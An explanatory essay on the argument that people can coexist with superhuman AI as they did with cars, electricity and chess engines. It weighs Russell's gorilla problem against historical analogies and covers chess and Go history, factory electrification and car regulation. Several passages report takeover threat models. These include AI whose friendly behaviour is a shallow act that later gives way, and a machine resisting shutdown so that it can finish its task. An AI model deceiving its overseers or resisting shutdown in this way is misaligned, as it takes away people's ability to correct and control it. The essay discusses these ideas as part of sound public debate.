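# Can people coexist with highly capable machines? The argument from cars, electricity, the internet and chess

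## What coexistence means, and how the argument from earlier machines runs

The argument from earlier machines is a reply to the fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will come to dominate people. Its proponents point to cars, electricity, the internet and chess computers. People put these machines to use, rearranged their lives around them and stayed in charge, without trying to outrun cars or outcalculate computers. On this view, people can expect to do much the same with AI. How weak the argument is depends on what someone wants to prove with it, though critics tend to treat it as too weak to need an answer.

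### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI, gave the fear its best-known form, which he calls the gorilla problem. In the version that the Taipei Times (2024) printed, the human line branched off by chance from the ancestors of today's gorillas about 10 million years ago, and the branch with the bigger brains took over the planet. Gorillas are still much stronger than people, but their strength has helped them little. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson in an interview, "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." He does not want people to end up in the same position relative to a superintelligence, a machine much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

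Domination in this debate means, roughly, a state in which machines, not people, decide what happens to people, and people cannot reverse it. It does not require cruelty or ill will. Gorillas are in a similar position with people. Nobody set out to put them there, and many people now work and pay to keep them alive, but every species of great ape is endangered or critically endangered, and whether the decline stops is up to people. Fortson suggested that a far superior AI would hardly keep working for people, since people are the gorillas in this story. Russell, who worries about who holds the power, resisted the idea that machines would treat people as people have treated other animals.

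Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sets out the worry in steps. Intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species. People are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence. They will therefore have to keep power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. The mathematician Alan Turing was blunter in a 1951 lecture that Russell quotes: "we should have to expect the machines to take control." Russell concludes that people have a problem to solve, and he thinks a different way of designing AI could solve it.

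### The reply in four premises

The argument from earlier machines denies that superior ability leads to this result. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines far better than people at something have existed for a long time.
2. People used these machines instead of competing with them on their own ground.
3. None of these machines came to dominate people.
4. Advanced AI is like these machines in the respects that matter.

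Therefore advanced AI need not dominate people.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second and third are claims about history, and they seem safe under the definition of domination just given. Cars have killed a great many people and reshaped whole cities, but people decided to build the ring roads and could in principle remove them. The fourth premise extends the argument from the past to the future, and nearly all the serious disagreement is about it.

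The words "need not" in the conclusion are ambiguous. On a weak reading, they mean only that superior skill does not by itself bring domination. The first and third premises are enough to prove this, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that whatever outdoes people at a task will end up ruling them. A pocket calculator is one counterexample, and Russell himself provides another. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. This has given chimpanzees no power over anyone.

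On a strong reading, the conclusion is a forecast that society will absorb AI as it absorbed the earlier machines. The weak conclusion gives this forecast very little support. Someone could accept that skill alone never brings domination and still put the chance that AI will dominate people at 90 per cent, because of something AI has besides skill.

Russell's article lists arguments that he thinks hardly deserve refuting. The first is that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because "calculators didn't take over the world". The second is that machines cannot kill millions of people in the future because they never have in the past. He is right that both fail as they stand, since each goes from the third premise to the strong conclusion without the fourth. But his dismissal of them does not count against the weak conclusion, and his own definition of power helps to explain why that conclusion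 is true. A calculator has no objectives, so no amount of skill at arithmetic could give it power in his sense.

### Survival, livelihood and control

Coexistence means people and highly capable machines continuing to exist side by side. People use the word for at least three different hopes, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

In one sense, coexistence means only that people survive. Gorillas coexist with humanity in this sense, for now. Russell says chimpanzees survive only because people allow it, which shows how little this kind of coexistence can guarantee.

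In the sense of livelihood, coexistence means that people can still earn a living. Russell gave an example in a World Economic Forum podcast. In the half-automated warehouses of companies such as Amazon, robots fetched the shelves and a human worker picked out the goods, because picking was still too hard for a robot. He estimated that three or four million people worldwide had that job. The warehouses were already laid out so that a robot with good enough hands could stand where the worker stood. Those workers would then lose their jobs, even though the robot would put them in no physical danger and give no one orders.

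Control is the hope that people will keep deciding what happens to them and be able to undo what they come to regret. Russell illustrates the loss of control with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which machines look after everything and people grow feeble. Everyone in such a world might be well fed, but nobody would be able to run it. Russell thinks people could gradually choose this life, because exertion is tiring and they would keep building machines that were a little too helpful.

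Some of these hopes can be met without the others. A society that taxed its machines and paid everyone a pension could survive and stay in control while most people lost their livelihood. Forster's characters have only survival. The conclusion of the argument from earlier machines is about domination, and so about control. Nothing about wages follows from it, although people who hear that AI will be "like electricity" often take comfort about wages too.

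### Narrow and general machines, tools and agents

A domain is the range of tasks a machine's skill covers, such as chess or road transport. A narrow machine is skilled in only one domain. Fortson describes a contest between five experienced lawyers and a program for reading contracts. The program found 94 per cent of the faulty passages in 26 seconds, while the lawyers found 85 per cent and took 92 minutes on average. The program could do nothing outside contracts, so a lawyer who lost to it could still turn to every other part of a lawyer's work.

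A general machine can do, or learn to do, most tasks that people do, including tasks that nobody has invented yet. Russell uses the term "general-purpose AI" for a system that quickly learns to perform well in any setting where people can. Electricity is not general in this sense, even though nearly every trade uses it. Someone had to design the lamp, the motor and the refrigerator separately, and people still had to do whatever each new appliance could not, whereas a general machine would take on new tasks itself.

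The other distinction is who chooses the steps. A tool acts only as a person directs, step by step or within a fixed function. If a driver steers a car at a wall, the car hits it. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and changes them when something blocks the way. Computer scientists also use "agent" more loosely, for anything that perceives and acts. In the podcast, Russell counts even a thermostat, at the bottom of a continuum with human beings at the top. The narrower meaning matters here, and it excludes the thermostat, which has a fixed function and would not shut an open window to keep a room warm. Agency in this narrower sense still comes in degrees. A navigation program that plans a new route when a road closes has a little agency, but only over routes.

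The two distinctions are independent. A chess program plans its own moves skillfully but is still a narrow machine, and a general machine could be a tool that only answered questions, on any subject. However, most of the machines in the argument's first premise are narrow tools, while the machine in the gorilla problem is a general agent. The fourth premise therefore has to extend the argument both from narrow machines to general ones and from tools to agents.

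### Who believes it and who does not

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known scientist on the reassuring side. He helped pioneer deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks) and led AI research at Facebook for years. Russell quotes him as saying that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. If so, engineers can build intelligent machines that have no urge to dominate.

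Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, come closer to arguing from history. They call AI a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, and expect it to spread slowly enough for people to adjust. A notice by Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center quotes their complaint that both utopians and pessimists tend to treat AI as "a separate species". That complaint applies to the basic premise of the gorilla problem, which is a story about species.

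Russell is the main opponent of the argument from earlier machines, though he does not think coexistence is impossible. Some researchers say that people and machines can live together as long as they work in teams. Russell replies in *Scientific American* that this will not work unless the machines share the people's goals. He thinks engineers would have to work to achieve coexistence, and that the good record of calculators is no substitute for that work.

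Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more pessimistic than Russell. Soares has guessed that at some point an AI system will begin to generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its good behaviour will turn out to have been shallow. Yudkowsky has compared such a system's friendly character to a part that an unseen actress is playing for now. If they are right, a long period of peaceful dealings with AI would be poor evidence about what comes afterwards, though still better evidence than a long period of peaceful dealings with cars.

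### What an argument from analogy has to show

The essay *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the form of such arguments as "B leads to C; A is like B; therefore A leads to C." Its example is that governments regulate cigarettes because cigarettes may do more harm than good, and AI may also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. No two things are similar in all ways, so the argument depends on A and B being similar enough in the relevant ways. In the argument from earlier machines, B is the car or the calculator, A is advanced AI, and C is the absence of domination.

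A similarity is relevant if it helped to produce the outcome. If a bridge has stood for a century, that is some reason to drive a lorry over another bridge with the same girders, because the girders held the first one up. It is no reason to trust a bridge that shares only its coat of paint. So whoever argues from the calculator to AI has to say what kept the calculator harmless and then show that AI has it too. It isn't enough that both are machines or that both run on electricity. The likely causes are that a calculator has one small domain, that it pursues nothing, that anyone can switch it off without resistance, and that society had years to get used to it. If any of these kept calculators harmless and AI lacks it, the good record of calculators is weak evidence about AI.

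It is not obvious that the gorilla problem passes the same test. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* attributes the gorillas' fate to a drive to dominate, which intelligence only makes more effective. On this account, the drive comes from natural selection, a brutal competition that produced both people and gorillas and tends to make creatures selfish and aggressive. AI has a different history, because human designers, customers and regulators choose which systems to keep, much as dog breeders have for thousands of years got rid of dogs that bite. The right comparison would then be with domestication.

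Human Progress considers an objection from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and between armies is itself a kind of natural selection and will favour selfish systems. It replies that people still decide which systems to develop and release, but this reply holds only as long as they do. It also concedes that breeding has never fully removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle or pigs. Russell would add that a machine could resist being switched off without any such instinct, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. If he is right, the fact that machines did not evolve by natural selection protects us less than it seems to. The comparison with gorillas cannot settle the question, because humans were both the cleverer species and an evolved, competitive one, and either explanation predicts the same result.

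Russell himself points out a further difference. In *Human Compatible* (2019), which made his case to the general public, he compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of a superior alien civilisation, but adds that people have some say over AI, as they would not over aliens. Because people design AI, they can at least try to design it well, whereas gorillas had no say over how the human brain evolved.

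Matthew Barnett, who writes on the future of AI, wants both sides to stop arguing by analogy (*Against most AI risk analogies*, 2024). He collects the comparisons that worried people have used: an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus, the sorcerer's apprentice, nuclear weapons. He says these can help explain an idea, but people keep mistaking them for evidence, and they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems behave. They are also selective. One researcher had likened training AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear off its keeper's face when grown. Barnett asks why it should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a gentle upbringing could fail, but not how likely that is.

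Barnett accepts analogy as an argument only when it is used to estimate a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. This requires looking for all the relevant cases, not just those that suit the argument. His own expectations are fairly close to those of the coexistence camp. He foresees AI systems that develop within human society, learn from human data and fill roles that people have shaped for them, but he offers this as a picture, not as an argument.

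Barnett's rule counts against the argument from earlier machines. Cars, electricity, the internet and chess are hand-picked, famous successes. A fuller list would have to include the horses that engines replaced, and perhaps the human societies that met others with better weapons. People disagree about where the list should end, and the base rate depends on the answer. One can reply to Barnett that nobody can study superintelligent machines directly because they do not exist yet, and that an "extrapolation of current trends" also rests on a judgement about which past the future will resemble. This reply seems fair, and it means that analogies are hard to avoid, but it does not support any particular analogy.

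### "But AI is different"

People who argue from the historical record are soon told that AI is different. Critics think this reply is too easy to make. If someone shows that people have kept control of an unwilling population for centuries, the reply is that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. If someone shows that a bottleneck is holding back progress, the reply is that a cleverer system would find a way round it. If one may always imagine a future system powerful enough to make the comparison fail, no fact about the past or present can count against the fear. This might explain why well-informed people with the same facts put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. The critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to national income, so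 armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

Defenders of the reply concede part of this. They say history is a decent guide to how quickly a technology spreads through an economy, but a poor guide to whether AI could take over all mental work. Electricity and television never did, but nobody could have described how they might. People can describe how AI might, because a machine that learns intellectual tasks could learn the ones that people are paid to do. There are no past cases from which to judge whether people could lose control of their future to machines, and reasoning from concepts is unreliable but has no obvious replacement.

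The point about historians also weakens the reassuring argument. An argument from analogy depends on knowing why the earlier machines turned out harmless, and if experts cannot agree on the causes of what has already happened, that knowledge is less certain than the list of premises suggests. The claim that "AI is different" can be called immune to evidence only when the difference is left vague or specified after the fact. If someone says in advance that AI has no fixed domain, or that it can pursue goals of its own, people can check that claim against the systems they are building.

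## Chess and Go after machines became unbeatable

Chess is the clearest test of the argument from earlier machines. Players compete on skill alone and keep exact records of it, and for roughly twenty years nobody has been able to beat the best programs. People still play, and some still make a living from it, but how reassuring this is depends on why they do.

### From Deep Blue to the end of the centaur

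In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. He narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 but lost the rematch in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) puts the $10 million machine's speed at 200 million positions a second. He thought it was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, but that did not make him feel any better about losing to it.

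A chess program, or engine, tries out moves, the replies to them, and so on. There are too many possible games (about 10^120) to follow every line to the end, so the engine stops at some depth and scores the position using a rule called the evaluation function. In the 1990s grandmasters and programmers wrote this function by hand, but they could not express much of what a grandmaster knows as rules. Kasparov suspected that IBM had secretly let a strong player help Deep Blue. He never proved it, but the sociologist Anicker (2025) points out in *When machines take over* that the charge made sense at the time. Deep Blue calculated better than any person but still judged quiet positions badly, so human advice would have improved its play.

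Kasparov introduced a new kind of contest in León in 1998, when he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each used a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With the computers, they drew 3–3, because the machines caught the tactical errors Topalov would otherwise have made. People came to call a player paired with a chess engine a centaur.

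The centaurs' best-known success came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and machines. According to Kasparov, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was stronger than Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won the tournament. They beat grandmasters who had better computers because they were good at directing their machines to look deeply into the right positions. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the computer mattered more than chess talent or computing power.

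*“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a more modest role for the human, who mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed. This stopped being worth doing as the engines grew stronger. The choice mattered again when engines of very different design appeared, but by then a program was making it.

The exact date when people stopped adding anything to an engine's play is uncertain. In *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the best engine reaches Kasparov's 1985 level in 2002 and the highest human rating in the data in 2006. Teams of a human and an engine, known as centaurs, kept an advantage over engines alone for some years after that. Anicker quotes a former challenger for the world title, who said in a 2024 broadcast that ten years earlier he would happily have played against a supercomputer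 using a normal laptop and his own knowledge, but that he was no longer sure he would be of any use to a supercomputer. Anicker dates the end of the centaurs' advantage to 2017, when human intervention could only make an engine play worse. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still described opening research as joint work between human and engine in about 2018, but ChessBase was promoting a database of correspondence games.

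In 2017 Google's laboratory DeepMind produced AlphaZero, which had no human chess knowledge in its evaluation function. It began with random moves, played an enormous number of games against itself and adjusted the function after wins and losses. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principle, beat the best conventional engine in 2019 while calculating about a thousandth as many moves. It was better at choosing which lines to examine. That skill is close to what people call intuition, the last advantage humans could still bring to a "centaur" team of a person and an engine.

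After computers overtook human chess players, teams of humans and computers stayed ahead of computers alone for perhaps ten years, and twenty at most. This offers some encouragement to people who hope to keep their place by working in teams with AI, but it also suggests that the advantage would be temporary.

### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength by the Elo rating, a number that goes up when a player does better than the ratings predicted and down when the player does worse. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, the weaker player's expected score per game is

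1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. Equal players expect half a point each. Someone 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9 points from 100 games.

*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* reports that Magnus Carlsen of Norway had the highest human rating in August 2025, at 2,839, and that the engine Stockfish 17 was rated above 3,600. Anicker gives Stockfish's rating in April 2025 as 3,642. That makes the gap 803 points, which gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1/103 per game under the Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(803/400)). In a 100-game match, he could expect about two draws and 98 losses. A good club player rated 2,000 would face similar odds against Carlsen.

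Even this probably overstates his chances. Engines get their ratings by playing other engines, so their scale is only loosely tied to the human one, and Anicker thinks no elite player could hope to win a single game. The gap is even wider in Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has ever passed a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, reached 5,185. By the same formula, the best player in history would score one point in about 1,600 games.

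### What happened to the players

Anicker, who worked through 271 hours of commentary on the leading tournaments from 2013 to 2024, describes more tournaments, bigger prize funds and a new audience for chess on video platforms. Many people had predicted after Kasparov's defeat that the public would lose interest in the game. In the spring of 2025 Carlsen played a single game against the users of Chess.com, and a reported 143,000 people voted on the moves, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*.

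Engines helped to bring in this audience. Chess used to be nearly impossible to follow live, and its small audience of club players studied the printed moves weeks later. At the 2013 world championship the commentators deliberately worked without engines, so anyone at home with a laptop knew more about the position than the masters on the screen. From 2014 broadcasters showed a bar beside the board that indicates which side is ahead in the engine's evaluation, and by how much, without revealing the best move. A beginner can now tell from a sudden shift in the bar that a champion has just blundered. Streaming would presumably have enlarged the audience anyway, so engines were not the only cause of the growth, but they plainly did not drive people away.

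The effects on top players have been more mixed. They memorise long sequences worked out by engines. One French grandmaster, 18 moves into his favourite opening, faced a piece sacrifice that his opponent had prepared by computer. A commentator in 2024 complained of a "terrible" disconnect between what players have memorised and what they understand. All 12 slow games of the 2018 world championship ended in draws. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* reports that Carlsen later stopped defending his title, turned towards faster games, in which people make more mistakes, and promoted a form of chess whose shuffled starting positions make memorised openings largely useless.

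Human chess now depends on policing in a way that it did not before, because a phone can beat any grandmaster. In 1997 Kasparov suspected that a person was helping a computer, whereas players now suspect one another of using computers to cheat. By 2010 online chess sites were already running programs that looked for suspiciously good moves. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after a defeat and later accused his opponent of cheating, which the opponent denied.

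People slowly got better at chess. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of a strong engine. The twenty best players improved gradually from the mid-1990s, when engines became good enough to learn from, and by 2010 they chose the engine's top move about 2 percentage points more often. The best juniors improved abruptly around 1999, as powerful home computers and the internet spread. Bobby Fischer's record for the youngest grandmaster, 15 years and 6 months, lasted from 1958 until 1991; the record is now 12 years and 4 months. The new engines of the late 2010s brought no further jump, and the top players became slightly less accurate. Anicker attributes this to players deliberately choosing second-best moves to get their human opponents away from what those opponents had memorised.

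The improvement in Go was much more sudden. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and superhuman programs came out over the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. The professional's score was 100 minus the number of percentage points by which their move fell short of KataGo's. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gave 52, the professional scored 97.

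The scores hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17. Moves of a familiar kind improved by about 0.6 points on average, a substantial gain because a player makes thirty moves in that part of the game. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game on record. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, nearly all of that gap disappeared, and players made them earlier in the game.

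The professionals' improvement does not appear to come only from memorising the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and the remaining moves still improved. The improvement also appeared between moves 21 and 50, when almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the machine's line. Because KataGo also scores the moves, playing more like it raises a player's score, but it is stronger than any human, so playing more like it generally means playing better. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues cite better evidence from South Korea, where Go players in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did.

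Lee Sedol is a contrary case. Shortly after the match he said that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more. In November 2019, at 36, he retired, telling the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an opponent nobody could defeat. He could still earn a living at Go, but he no longer saw the point of it, and none of the three senses of coexistence covers that loss. Most of his colleagues did not follow him. *Opening strategies in the game of go* draws on 31,559 games by 1,852 human players from 2016 to 2024. Still, a profession can flourish while some of the people who cared most about being the best no longer find it worthwhile.

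### Why people still play

When Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 made people gloomy about the future of chess, others replied that people still run races although cars are faster. Kasparov calls the comparison spurious, because cars do not help anyone run faster, whereas engines have changed how people play chess. He is right about training, but the comparison was meant to explain why the public still watches, and it does explain that. Spectators at a race or a chess match want to see which person wins. As Anicker puts it, they want players who fight, suffer and make mistakes, and an engine that never blunders is dull to watch. Amateurs play because they enjoy it, and a game between two friends is no less enjoyable because Stockfish exists.

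Correspondence chess shows what happens when players can consult engines during a game and take days over each move. Of the 136 games in the 32nd world championship by correspondence, 119 were draws, according to a report reposted on Slashdot, and some of the decisive games turned on human error. In the discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, one side thinks that computing power and diligence matter most but that a person may still have an edge, while the other would remove the person altogether. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a player who won a North American event in 1996, calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine for other work. Chess at the board is the same game, and the same engines could play it, so only the rule against using them keeps it a contest between people.

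People still enforce the rules of chess, and an engine's strength gives it no control over the game as an institution. The international federation FIDE, the websites, the sponsors and the players decide who may enter, how long games last and who gets the prize money. When Carlsen wanted more games and faster ones in the world championship, he argued with FIDE. Deep Blue is an even clearer example, because it had no way to prevent its own shutdown and made no attempt to. After it beat Kasparov, the world champion, he wanted a rematch, but IBM had the publicity it was after and quickly ended the project.

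Engines have, however, taken over the authority to judge which moves are objectively good. Commentators used to defend rival schools of thought about good play. Now they check the engine's evaluation bar, and if they admire a move that the engine rates poorly, they tend to call it good "practically speaking". One commentator jokingly thanked the "silicon overlords" for new ideas. Anicker takes the joke half seriously, because people no longer have any say in that judgement. But people defer to engines because they want to know the right answer, and doing so has not given engines any control over the rules.

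Chess also survived partly through luck. If an engine had found a sure way to win or draw that people could memorise, they might have stopped playing. Programmers did solve draughts, which is a simpler game.

### Work that people buy for its result

Unlike a chess match, most work is valued mainly for its result. A patient who has a scan wants the radiologist to find the tumour, and would hardly accept a worse diagnosis just because a human made it. Anicker distinguishes activities that people value for the human participation itself, such as sport, art, religion, friendship and love, from those they value for the result, such as medicine and science. Customers who want only the result choose the better producer, or the cheaper one if the results are equally good.

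Arithmetic is the standard example of work that people lost to machines. Barak and Edelman recall in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that "computer" was once a human occupation, and that NASA still employed human computers for its space missions until the 1960s. Calculating machines did not take over any government, as defenders of the argument say, but they did the sums better and the occupation disappeared. Unlike chess, human calculation had no paying audience and no federation rules against using machines.

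Within chess, too, machines took over much of the work that people bought for its results, while the players whom people pay to watch kept their business. A talented child used to need a professional trainer for strong practice games, and Kasparov observes that a program at home now provides them. Analysts once found new opening moves, but engines now do this better. New jobs also appeared, such as streaming by people who are not great players but can turn an engine's analysis into a story.

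Anicker adds that the change may come more slowly where skill is hard to measure. Anyone who doubts that Stockfish is better than people can test this in ten minutes by playing it. No such test exists for journalism or poetry, so people in those fields can more easily insist that human work is better, and in poetry they may always be able to. Outside such fields, chess gives little reason to think people's livelihoods are safe, though whether displaced workers find other paid work is a further question about wages.

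### From the board to the world

People still play chess, but that does not show that a machine better than people at strategy in general would be equally harmless. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that superhuman play would probably not carry over into power. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science, and they allow for the sake of argument that someone may build a system with long-term plans of its own, but they doubt that it would beat humanity.

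People competing with a planning AI would have AI tools of their own. These tools would have short-term goals, such as producing a piece of code or a design that someone can check on its own merits. Barak and Edelman illustrate this contest by imagining two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.

They also think that very deep plans are much less useful in the real world than in chess. An engine can give up its queen because it has calculated an answer to every reply. In business or politics, vast numbers of people react to one another unpredictably, and beyond some point in the future even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of the largest firms averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, yet the executives earned three times as much. They infer that leadership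 does not go to the most intelligent people.

The argument from unpredictability works well against the idea that an AI could foresee everything. It is weaker against an AI that looks no further ahead than people do but judges each step better, acts faster, or works in thousands of copies. Leela overtook the older chess engines with far less calculation because it judged positions better. Poker involves chance and hidden information, but Kasparov saw programs gaining on strong players in 2010, and they have since beaten the best. Barak and Edelman anticipate this objection and reply that the world is more chaotic than poker. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much advantage greater skill would still give. The Swedish scores come from people who differ only moderately in ability, in a society where people choose the leaders.

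The team of people and AI tools that Barak and Edelman describe is, in effect, a centaur. Centaurs eventually lost their advantage in chess, but the argument requires them to keep it indefinitely in the wider world. Barak and Edelman have a reason to expect this, since chess is closed and predictable and the world is neither. But that reason depends on how the world differs from chess, so the history of chess doesn't support their conclusion.

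Yudkowsky uses chess to attack a different source of confidence. In his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr Humman, who considers himself a top-tier player in his small town, agrees to play Mr Assi, a visiting International Master. Humman gives himself a 40 per cent chance. A young woman looks up the figures and tells him that International Masters are rated 2,400 or higher and that he would need a rating of 2,330 for those odds, which is consistent with the Elo formula. Humman answers that no single number can capture a player's style, and that everyone at the top is stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

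Humman loses to Assi, who is playing two other people at the same time, editing an essay between moves, and holding back so that the game will last long enough to be instructive. Humman doesn't notice that Assi is holding back and attributes his loss largely to luck. He then proposes that they form a team, since he believes he could make up for some of Assi's weaknesses. He is right that no two players have the same strengths, but he knows nothing about chess that would help Assi.

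The difficulty in the story is real, because judging how much better someone's moves are takes a good part of the skill that produced them. A weaker player therefore tends to assume that the best possible play is not far above his own. If people judge AI in this way, they may believe they are still useful partners after they have become a hindrance, as the humans in some centaur teams presumably did. Chess has ratings to correct this mistake, but few other activities have a measure as reliable.

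The tale proves less about AI and power. Humman loses a game and some dignity, but Assi gains no control over him or the town. Assi also limits his own claim, saying that Humman must know many things Assi does not, and that one player can be "just better" than another because chess is a smaller universe than the Earth. Whether a machine could be just better at everything depends on how far its skill extends beyond any one domain, which even a wide gap in chess ratings cannot measure.

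## How people adapted to cars, electricity and the internet

Chess players adapted to engines within a single game whose rules they already controlled, but electricity, cars and the internet spread into nearly everything people do. To live with them, people had to rebuild factories and streets and change laws. The argument from earlier machines relies more on this history than on chess. People mostly adapted successfully, but slowly, and their success depended on conditions that a different kind of machine might not meet.

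### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In the 1980s computers were spreading fast, but productivity growth in the industrial countries was disappointingly slow. To explain this, the economist Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electric current and had also taken a long time to raise productivity.

Most factories of the 1870s had one engine, which ran on steam or water. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, the engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The shafts and belts all turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and one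 breakdown could stop the whole factory. Fire could also spread between floors through the holes made for the belts.

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and for years many of them simply put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This made sense because the shafts were already in place and everyone knew how to look after them. In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. The last step was to mount a motor on each machine and get rid of the shafts. By 1904 most observers expected this "unit drive" to become standard for nearly all large tools. Yet engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory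 in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

The main benefit was the freedom to move machines, not the saving in power. Energy made up between half a per cent and 3 per cent of the cost of a factory's product, so even a large saving there changed little. Without a shaft fixing each machine's position, a firm could arrange its machines in the order of the work, run travelling cranes under a clear ceiling and alter one department without stopping the others. Manufacturers who had made the change often reported 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Engineers heard these reports at a meeting in 1901, but firms that had gained nothing were presumably less likely to report their results.

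The national figures also show a large gain, but it came roughly twenty years later. The figures below are for American manufacturing and come from Devine, except for the electric share in 1919, which is from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
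|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 87 per cent in the forty years to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the next ten. Homes adopted electricity as slowly as factories did. Edison's lamp dates from 1879, but only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

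David put the delay down largely to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". A mill owner with a sound building and working shafts had little reason to pull them down, so the new layout had to wait for new factories. Large regional power stations supplied cheap current only after about 1914. This took political changes as well as better generators, because the utilities first had to escape regulation by town governments. Someone also had to work out the details for each kind of factory in each place, which gradually trained a body of architects and engineers who knew how to build for electricity.

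It is less certain how much of the surge electricity caused than that there was a delay. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time and labour became expensive. After 1920 an hour of industrial work cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier, and employers chose workers more carefully and tried harder to keep them. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his essay, David had also warned against taking the comparison between computing and electricity too literally.

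### Cars, and rules that came after the deaths

Adapting to cars was deadlier. The first motorists drove without licences on roads made for carts and horses, and few rules had been written for them. Massachusetts and Missouri began to require licences in 1903, but South Dakota did not until 1954. People without cars had to adapt too. In 1925 Los Angeles told pedestrians, who were used to walking wherever they liked, to keep to the crossings on busy streets.

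Courts had to decide who should pay when a badly made car injured someone. A wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and injured him, and the company argued that it owed him nothing because he had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court found for MacPherson in 1916, and other states gradually followed. Congress did not give the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles until 1966, and in 1984 New York became the first state to make drivers wear seat belts.

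In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles vehicles travelled. The rate was about 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.3 in 2023, so the risk per mile is now roughly a twentieth of what it was a century ago. Much of that fall came before there were any federal standards, and better roads, more practised drivers and better hospitals contributed to it as well as the law. Total deaths rose from around 13,000 in 1921 to around 41,000 in 2023 because Americans drive so much more. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the roads worldwide each year, more than nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries. People stayed in charge of cars throughout, but they also got used to a number of deaths that they would probably not accept from a new machine.

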